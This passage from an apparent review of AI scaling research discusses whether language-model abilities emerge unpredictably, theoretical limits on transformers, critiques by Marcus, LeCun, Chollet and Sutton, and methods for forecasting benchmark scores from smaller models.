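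To answer the scoring-rule objection, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This measure has no cutoff, yet it also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also explained why the Brier score, where lower is better, can give a false impression of progress. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A Brier score that falls smoothly toward 0.75 may therefore come from a model that is learning to spread its confidence evenly, and only a score below 0.75 indicates knowledge. Du and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened in the graphs of Schaeffer and colleagues, where by their estimate only the largest model did better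 than guessing. That interpretation depends on a guess about how the graphs were normalized.

This is good evidence that some jumps do not come from the scoring rule, though it supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. Only two of the four tests had continuous scores. Both are multiple-choice exams, so the threshold might be the point where a model learns how to answer questions in that format. However, scores on a reading test in the same format improved from the start, which counts against this explanation.

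The threshold is also of limited use for forecasting. The value of 2.2 applies only to models that use the same text and tokens, and Du and colleagues learned it by training models past it. They found no way to work out the threshold for a new task in advance, and warned that larger models might not reveal any more thresholds. Because the loss curve is so flat, a small error in a threshold would also mean a large error in the estimated compute.

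### The part played by chance

Nearly all the graphs in this dispute plot one training run for each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers repeat a run and change only the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Some runs succeeded with only three layers, well below the size at which most did.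 A researcher who trained one network of each size would probably see only the jump and conclude that smaller networks could not learn the task. On a similar counting task, performance rose abruptly with size for one seed and almost in a straight line for another.

The break between the two groups of runs remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. In these experiments, the size of the network changed only the odds that a run would fall in one group or the other.

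Fully training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers approximated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last part of a half-billion-parameter model to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because the models did not produce a valid answer. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs reached roughly the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with the 10% mixture. The runs also formed separate clusters in their loss on the MMLU answers, but not in their ordinary training loss.

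These models are small or partly reset, and the Qwen runs differed mostly in whether they had relearned the test's format. Nobody knows how often the seed decides whether a frontier model gains an important ability. The result still matters for forecasting because companies can rarely afford to train their largest model twice. Near a threshold, even a perfect theory of scaling could give only a probability that the next run will have the ability.

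### How many jumps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how abilities could appear suddenly while the loss curve shows no steps. It proposes that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. The network learns common skills first because they reduce the loss more than rare ones. On this account, the loss curve is smooth because it averages over a very large number of small jumps.

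The model also explains why the curve should be a power law. Suppose the text requires the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A network that has learned the n most common skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. The combined frequency of those other skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, and so is the avoidable part of the loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with twice the parameters learns twice as many skills, and this part of the loss follows a power law in model size with exponent α.

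A single skill barely affects such a curve. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly published language models. With that exponent, a network that already had 1,000 skills would lower its loss by about 0.008% if it learned one more. The margin of Marin's forecast was more than twenty times as wide, so a model could gain or lack such a skill without anyone noticing it in the loss.

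To check that the mechanism could work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial data set of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The positions differed between puzzles, and the network had to learn them. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others, following the frequencies in the theory. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

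In the Pythia models, which were trained on real text, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular size, as the theory suggests, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues think these tokens depend on several skills at once. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a combination of enough skills can fit almost any gradual curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. It proposes instead a "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. This matches the published exponents somewhat better, though not in every case.

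Other work supports the idea that an average can hide abrupt changes. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had concealed. Gradual changes may also underlie abrupt ones. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), transformers slowly learned useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Someone who knew which features to look for might have had some warning of the sudden improvement.

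Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting the order in which abilities appear would take more than knowing how often each skill occurs in the training data. They added tasks to the training text in the form of short sequences whose third token depended on the first two, for instance on which of them came earlier in a hidden order. In one experiment they kept the total number of examples the same but changed the spacing, putting either one example in every batch of text or 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Models learned less when the gaps were longer because they forgot more between examples. Two skills that are equally common in the data could therefore appear at different model sizes. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the same holds in models much larger than theirs.

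### What the dispute settled

The dispute changed how researchers can read the graphs of 2022, because a model that scores zero on a small test requiring exact answers may still have part of the skill. A more sensitive measure can show progress long before the model gives its first correct answer. Some jumps disappear under such a measure, but others remain, including those on the examinations that Du and colleagues used.

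Researchers also have good reason to doubt that an ability always appears at the same amount of training compute. Wei and colleagues warned that better data might lower the threshold, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model later beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, adding examples of a task had much the same effect as using a larger model. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples may often be the more efficient way to teach a model a rare skill. So a threshold of 10^23 operations, measured on models from 2022, is a poor guide to when a model trained on different data will acquire the same ability.

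Researchers have not settled whether anyone can name an important ability and its threshold beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor concede on AI Snake Oil that emergent abilities would be predictable if researchers found a measure that changes smoothly, but they think such measures are hard to find for tasks that combine several skills. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) object in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls can't be tested, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. The opposite claim, that particular abilities are unpredictable in principle, is also weak, because failed forecasts may only reflect poor methods, and one reliable method would refute the claim.

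Even a good measure doesn't help predict an ability that nobody thinks to test, and GPT-3 had two such abilities. According to Bowman, its developers seem to have discovered only after training that it could learn practical tasks from a few examples in its prompt. People discovered several months after its public release that it could reason step by step.

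## The view that architecture sets a limit

Some researchers think that scaling up today's models will never produce general intelligence, because something about how companies build them rules it out. If these researchers are right, a forecaster could know roughly where progress will stop without knowing which ability comes next.

The claim can only be tested if general intelligence is defined by what machines can do. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a collection of published arguments for such limits, uses a definition that requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It leaves out arguments that AI lacks some inner feature, such as consciousness, because a system without that feature could still transform the world.

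A few of the critics' arguments are mathematical proofs about the transformer itself. Most of the others concern training on text or keeping a model's parameters fixed after training, and a company could change either while keeping the transformer.

### The precedent of Perceptrons

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what a simple kind of neural network cannot do. Their perceptron computes the answer to a yes-or-no question about an image. Each of its detectors receives input from a few points of the image. A single output unit multiplies each detector's signal by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

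The simplest failure occurs when the network must detect whether exactly one of two points in an image is lit, with one detector for each point. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The network must output yes when either point is lit alone, so both weights must exceed t. It must output no when neither is lit, so t cannot be negative. Then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, and the network wrongly outputs yes when both points are lit. Training cannot fix this, because no choice of weights and threshold gives the right output in all four cases.

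Minsky and Papert proved a general version for parity, the question of whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Suppose no detector looks at more than d points. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so a network that computes it correctly still does so if its total is averaged over all rearrangements of the image. The averaged total is a polynomial of degree at most d in k, the number of lit points. For an image of n points, this polynomial must cross the network's threshold between k = 0 and k = 1, between k = 1 and k = 2, and so on up to k = n. A polynomial that crosses n times has degree at least n, so at least one detector must look at every point in the image. They also proved that telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires detectors that look at more and more points as images grow.

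A network with one extra layer can solve the two-point problem. One inner unit responds if at least one point is lit, another responds if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of such units could compute any logical function, and the book acknowledges that one could build a universal computer out of them. Many readers still thought its criticism applied to neural networks in general, and people often blame it for the decline of the field in the 1970s.

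Researchers lacked a good way to train the inner layers. In 1971 Minsky and Papert wrote that almost nothing was known about the powers of networks with an inner layer, and that they believed such networks could do little more than simple perceptrons. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues showed how to train such networks by working backwards from the error at the output. In their 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert still predicted that networks trained this way would get stuck on poor solutions and learn too slowly to scale up. Developers train today's language models by the same basic method.

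The 1969 theorems are still correct. The inference from them failed because it extended a proof about one design to other designs and relied on a guess about what those designs could learn.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists have since proved limits on transformers too. They compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another.

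In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that a shallow circuit can solve, meaning a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Each gate in such a circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. Theorists call the problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer, including the averaging by which a position collects information from the others, and then joins the circuits for all the layers. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, the combined circuit has a fixed depth.

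One task this appears to exclude is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The order after each instruction depends on the order before it. A person would follow the instructions one at a time, but the transformer has to process the whole list in a fixed number of parallel stages. Theorists widely believe that no circuit of fixed depth can find the final order for lists of every length. They believe the same about working out what follows from a set of facts and if-then rules, and about many planning problems.

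The proposed limit is unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it was still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If TC⁰ did contain them all, much of the supposed limit would disappear.

The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, which for some problems may mean very long ones. Merging each pair of neighbouring cup instructions into one halves the list. A list of 1,000 instructions therefore takes ten rounds of merging and a list of a million takes twenty, so a model with 100 layers could in principle handle an enormous list. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for if-then rules. In both cases a deeper model can handle longer inputs, so the theorem doesn't set a single limit on ability for all transformers.

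Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would probably have similar limits, because the parallel processing that lets companies train transformers at huge scale also keeps their computations shallow. Recurrent networks do more steps in sequence on a longer text, but they are much slower to train.

### What written reasoning adds

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* explicitly excludes models that read their own output, as a model does when it writes a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so each pass through the layers can use the result of the one before. The number of sequential operations therefore grows with the length of the reasoning.

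*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much power a transformer gains from different numbers of intermediate tokens, relative to the length of the input.

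| Intermediate steps | Steps if n is 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what a circuit of fixed depth can do |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | Slightly more at most |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups with their 120 possible orders |
| In proportion to n² | About 1,000,000 | Tell whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another |
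| Up to any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Solve every problem in polynomial time |

Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate an ordinary computer program. At each step, the model writes a token that records what the program changed in its memory. When the program reads a memory cell, the model looks back for the most recent token that records a change to that cell. The proof assumes small departures from the standard transformer, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 result that removes one of the main idealizations for models with no limit on the length of their reasoning.

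Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four kinds of problem. One was modular addition, which can be done in parallel. A single layer was enough to learn parity (addition modulo 2), which the perceptron could not solve. The other three problems, which seem to require sequential steps, were composing a series of permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. On these, the models needed a great many layers or failed when they had no chain of thought. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers.

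Running a model for many steps can take a lot of computation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a million steps would take at least 1.4 × 10^17 operations. A model that can hold 256,000 tokens at a time has room for n² steps on an input of n tokens only if n is less than about 500. Merrill and Sabharwal think it is probably impractical to run a large model when the number of steps grows as a high power of the input length, although some problems may need fewer steps than their proof uses.

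The theorems that set limits hold for every possible setting of a model's parameters, so no training can overcome them. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them. The limits rule out only perfect answers on every input, so a model bound by them could still be right on nearly all the inputs that people give it. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the theory with the behaviour of real models a central challenge.

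No known theorem rules out general intelligence in a transformer that can write out its reasoning. The situation was similar in 1971, when a limit had been proved for the simplest version of a design, but no one knew what a fuller version could learn. The best-known critics of language models mostly argue about learning.

### Generalizing beyond the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize well only to cases that resemble their training data. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes an experiment from 1997 in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers. Trained only on even numbers, the networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, for example by turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so the networks always wrote a 0 there. Adding more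 units or layers did not help.

People who see the same examples usually conclude that the rule is to copy the number. The networks learn to copy the number and end it with 0, which fits the examples just as well. The experiment therefore shows that the networks and people arrive at different rules, and that people tend to choose the more general one. It does not show faulty reasoning. Marcus reports that even seven-month-old infants can pick up abstract, rule-like patterns in two minutes.

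His explanation is that people use symbols that can stand for anything, as x does in algebra. If someone defines a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, a listener can immediately say who has one, without thousands of labelled examples. Symbol manipulation treats thinking as a kind of algebra. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus calls the dispute between this approach and supposedly brain-like networks perhaps the most fundamental debate in AI for nearly 70 years.

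The 2018 paper also gives evidence from more recent networks. One system had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall. It failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. In another experiment, researchers added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%.

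Marcus concedes that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but he argues that data are always finite and the world keeps producing new situations. Defenders of scaling can reply that a model trained on a large part of everything people have written will meet few tasks unlike any it has seen. In at least one area, this reply has held up better than Marcus expected. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but by 2023, according to Bowman, language models were passing many tests of common sense. The reply is weaker for tasks that nobody has written about, such as original research, where examples are scarce by definition.

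Marcus applied the argument to scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, unlike laws of physics, and that predicting words well is different from understanding. He opened the essay with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years.

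Marcus's timing was also poor. He had already warned in 2012 and 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and his 2018 paper opens with a remark by the researcher François Chollet that progress in vision and speech had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017. GPT-3 and nearly everything people now call generative AI came later. The argument about generalization doesn't depend on these dates, but anyone who used it to forecast the next few years would have expected too little progress.

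Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He told Communications of the ACM that language models resemble fast, automatic human thought and classical AI resembles slow deliberation, and that combining them would get researchers only part of the way. In 2025 he argued that models that write and run computer code had proved him right, because the code manipulates symbols. That supports his point about symbols but weakens the case for a limit on language models, since developers added this tool and kept the transformer that writes the code.

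### Accumulating errors and world models

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and longtime chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 talks that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers. His argument assumes that each step has a probability e of going wrong, that errors are independent, and that later steps cannot repair them. The chance of completing n steps correctly is then (1 − e)^n, the same formula that makes gains on long tasks look abrupt. With an error rate of 1%, a model completes 1,000 steps about 4 times in 100,000. Completing 1,000 steps half the time would require an error rate of 0.07%, and completing 10,000 steps half the time would require a rate ten times lower.

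The arithmetic is correct, but it would apply equally to a person who never checked her work. The conclusion also depends on both assumptions, and in practice errors tend to cluster in tasks that a model finds difficult. If a model attempts 1,000-step tasks, makes no errors on nine out of ten, and errs at 10% of the steps in the tenth, its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 90% of the tasks.

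The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. If a model corrects a share c of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from e to e × (1 − c). The next table keeps e at 1% and assumes that corrections cause no new errors.

| Share of errors repaired | Lasting errors per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% |
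| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |

A chain of thought lets a model make such repairs, because it can reread what it has written and change course. When the model writes a program, failed tests also alert it to errors. The formula can't show how many errors a model will catch. LeCun's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that models trained to predict text cannot learn to check themselves well, which only experiments can settle.

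LeCun also objects that text contains too little information about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that about two million bytes per second reach the brain through the eyes. The total is about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, and most of it concerns things that people rarely write down. LeCun wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation. The system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. The model would predict a simplified description of the next situation, because most details in a video, such as the movement of every leaf, are unpredictable and irrelevant to the plan.

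LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build such systems. His prototypes at Meta were made largely of transformers, so he objects to what language models learn to predict and how they produce answers. His objection would not apply to a transformer trained in another way. It is also unclear how much physical knowledge a model needs for work that people do entirely in text, such as mathematics or programming.

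### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that most tests of AI measure skill at fixed tasks instead of intelligence. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a chess program that has played millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after an afternoon.

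To measure this efficiency, Chollet made a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that developers could not train on them. He argues that a language model holds a large collection of learned procedures, which it can retrieve and blend, but that a really new problem requires it to put together a new procedure. In his view, more pretraining enlarges the collection without adding the ability to build new procedures.

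Chollet aimed this argument at pretraining, and he changed his assessment when the method changed. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, and that more compute for GPT-4 would not have produced the same result. He still thinks learning efficiency is the main thing missing, and his company, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks with a search for short programs.

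Sutton's criticism is more surprising, because people who believe in scaling often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson". In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts. A language model in ordinary use does not change its parameters, however a conversation turns out. Sutton suggested that language models might become another example of his lesson, because they depend heavily on human knowledge and systems that learn from their own experience could eventually overtake them.

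A panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) supports part of this. Its chapter on robots and other AI with a body argues that a system can't learn how to act just by reading text or watching video, whereas one that acts can test and revise its ideas about cause and effect. It adds that a body is sufficient for this but not strictly necessary. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks already gives a language model something similar, since the model learns from whether its code works. But that learning stops when the company releases the model, and it works best where a computer can check the result.

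These arguments are strongest in combination. A language model learns most of what it knows from text that people have already written, and there is little such text about a new job in a particular office or a new field of research. A person would learn this work by practising it for months, but a released model can't update its parameters through practice. It can keep notes and reread them, but this helps only as long as the notes fit into its input and it can use them well, and a larger pretraining run removes none of these limits.

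Defenders of today's models answer that notes and examples in the input may be enough, since GPT-3 could already pick up simple tasks from a few examples. They also say that a company can collect a model's experience and use it to train the next version. If they are wrong, companies would need models that keep learning after release. That would be a serious limit on present methods, but the argument does not rule out a transformer that keeps learning in this way.

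### How many researchers agreed

In a spring 2022 survey of 480 language technology researchers, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, 51% agreed that "expert-designed strong inductive biases" would be necessary to solve some important problems in the field, according to Bowman. An inductive bias is anything in a system's design that makes it favour some rules over others. The survey's examples were universal grammar, symbolic systems and components modelled on human cognition. Because the statement mentioned only "some" problems, a person could agree with it and still expect language models to do most things.

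Bowman points out that typical models of the time faced hard limits on how much text they could take in, how much contact they had with the world during training and how much computation they could spend on each word. He thought it plausible that further research within the same general approach would remove all three. The theorems describe the last of these limits, which long chains of thought have since relaxed.

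For its 2025 report, the AAAI panel of 24 experienced researchers surveyed others in the field on the broader question of whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, so the survey is weaker evidence of what researchers at the companies that train the largest models think. The panel also listed weaknesses similar to those that Marcus, LeCun and Sutton describe, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and reasoning about causes.

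The question behind the 76% figure did not mention language models or any architecture, although the figure is often quoted as a vote against language models. Someone who thinks that more compute will be enough only together with ordinary research progress could also have answered "unlikely". The survey was also taken when many researchers thought scaling had stalled. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* quotes Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the report's authors, as saying that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued about a year earlier. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 is hard to reconcile with a lasting plateau. AAAI also reports that 75% of respondents thought a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research.

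## Forecasting a larger model's test scores from smaller models

The argument that AI capabilities are unpredictable would be much weaker if researchers could predict a far larger model's test scores from those of a few small models. They have tried many methods, with errors ranging from less than one percentage point to almost 90.

### GPT-4's programming score

The best-known attempt appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Before the run ended, it also registered predictions of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It based these on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used only information it had before the run.

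OpenAI did not extrapolate the share of problems solved. It worked with each problem's pass rate, meaning the share of a model's attempts that succeed, and averaged the logarithms of these rates over many problems. The average followed a power law in training compute, C, with two fitted constants, α and k:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

On this scale, improving from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 is as large a gain as improving from one in ten to succeeding every time.

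However, the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method fails on problems that the small models never solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. So the forecast covered skills that the small models already had to some degree, and excluded the problems where a new ability would have been most surprising.

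The same report describes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome went against them. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

### From compute to loss to score

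Most current methods predict a score in two steps, as Krajewski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They first use compute to predict an intermediate quantity that changes smoothly, such as pretraining loss or the average log-probability of the correct answer, and then use that quantity to predict the test score.

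The second step usually requires an S-shaped curve, because scores start near chance and cannot exceed 100%. If loss falls steadily as compute grows, the two steps combine into one curve:

score = f + (1 − f) / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

Here f is the score from guessing, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and s is the steepness. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a similar curve to HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, with f set at 25% because each question has four options.

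Suppose a developer has a test of 1,000 four-option questions and wants to predict the score of a model trained with 10^24 operations. The table gives the scores for three possible curves, two steep (s = 2.5) and one gradual (s = 1.25).

| Training compute | Steep, halfway at 10^24 | Steep, halfway at 10^26 | Gradual, halfway at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| 10^22 | 25.5% | 25.0% | 26.7% |
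| 10^23 | 30.7% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| 10^24 | 62.5% | 25.5% | 41.7% |
| 10^25 | 94.3% | 30.7% | 62.5% |

If the developer's largest model so far used 10^22 operations and scored 26%, that score fits all three curves. Chance typically shifts a score on 1,000 questions by about 1.4 points. But the curves give 62.5%, 25.5% and 41.7% for the planned model. The developer would need about 30,000 questions to tell the two steep curves apart at 10^22 operations.

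The developer needs more than one model above chance to tell the curves apart. A score of 30.7% at 10^23 operations rules out the second curve but fits the first and third equally well, because a steep rise that starts late can pass through the same point as a gradual one that starts early. Another model trained with more compute would separate them. At about 3 × 10^23 operations, for example, the first curve gives 41.7% and the third 35.0%.

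In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve to the AIME scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%, but the model scored 12%.

Even with an accurate loss forecast, a developer still has to find out at what loss the test score starts to rise. Marin's Delphi team could predict loss to within a fraction of a percent, but its models still scored no better than chance on the test it wanted to forecast. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the team fitted the second step, which predicts the score from loss, to models from outside the suite.

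### What multiple-choice scoring hides

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast even when models do better than chance. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step in scoring where predictability disappears. Using five model families and twelve tests, they calculated how closely models' results on each question tracked their training compute.

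On a test of school science, the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one, which ignores every other possible output, reduced that share to 40%. Marking each answer only as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong ones 0.2, it gets the question right. If it still gives the correct option 0.4 but gives one wrong option 0.6, it gets the question wrong. Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one. A larger model could therefore raise the correct option from 2% to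 20% and a wrong one from 1% to 30%, and so miss a question that a smaller model got right.

These shifts don't cancel out over many questions. The Brier score smoothed some of the jumps discussed in the dispute over scoring rules, but it does little to restore the relation with compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They did not show that this works, and the probabilities of wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude between two questions even when the correct answer is equally probable on both.

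### How often a simple trend appears

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

Some trends also depended on seemingly minor details. When researchers measured loss on C4, a large collection of text, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to do better on a reading test than models trained on C4 with the same loss. The order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences.

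The 39% figure may underestimate the share of tests that could be forecast. It counts a flat stretch followed by a steep rise as irregular, though an S-curve might describe it well. In one of the studies that Lourie and colleagues compared, scores on one test seemed to show no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. But the figure could also be too high, since a curve that fits known scores may not predict the next model's score.

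Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) notes that David Owen, in an earlier study, could predict average performance on BIG-bench but not performance on its individual tasks.

Krajewski and colleagues found much more regularity in controlled conditions. They kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed and related accuracy directly to compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. The logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tests, much as OpenAI had found for pass rates. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 40% to 55%, the law predicts 68% after a second tenfold increase and 78% after a third.

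The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues varied little except scale. They also fitted their law only to models that already scored above chance, as van Adrichem and colleagues point out. Lourie and colleagues included tests on which small models scored no better than chance, and compared studies with different set-ups.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how close the smaller models are to the target in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller and less fully trained Pythia models to predict how often the 12-billion-parameter version would solve problems on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when they used models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With only weaker models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI forecast across a factor of 1,000 in compute,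 but only on problems that it had selected because small models could sometimes solve them.

### Predicting one test from others

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this cost by using about 100 public models that other groups had trained. These models are hard to compare by compute because some companies get much more ability from the same amount.

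Ruan and colleagues started with a table with a row for each model and a column for each standard test. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a few combined scores can reproduce most of the table. For 77 models from 21 families, the first combined score, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which emphasize reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each family, the first combined score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fitted an S-curve to predict the result they were interested in from the three combined scores.

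They tried this on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. By fitting the curves to weaker models, including many that did only slightly better than chance, they could often predict where stronger models would begin to succeed. With data from so many models, they could see that the apparent jump was a steep but smooth rise. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well. They also used weaker models' results to predict how GPT-4 would do on tests of multi-step tasks, and found that programming ability was especially informative.

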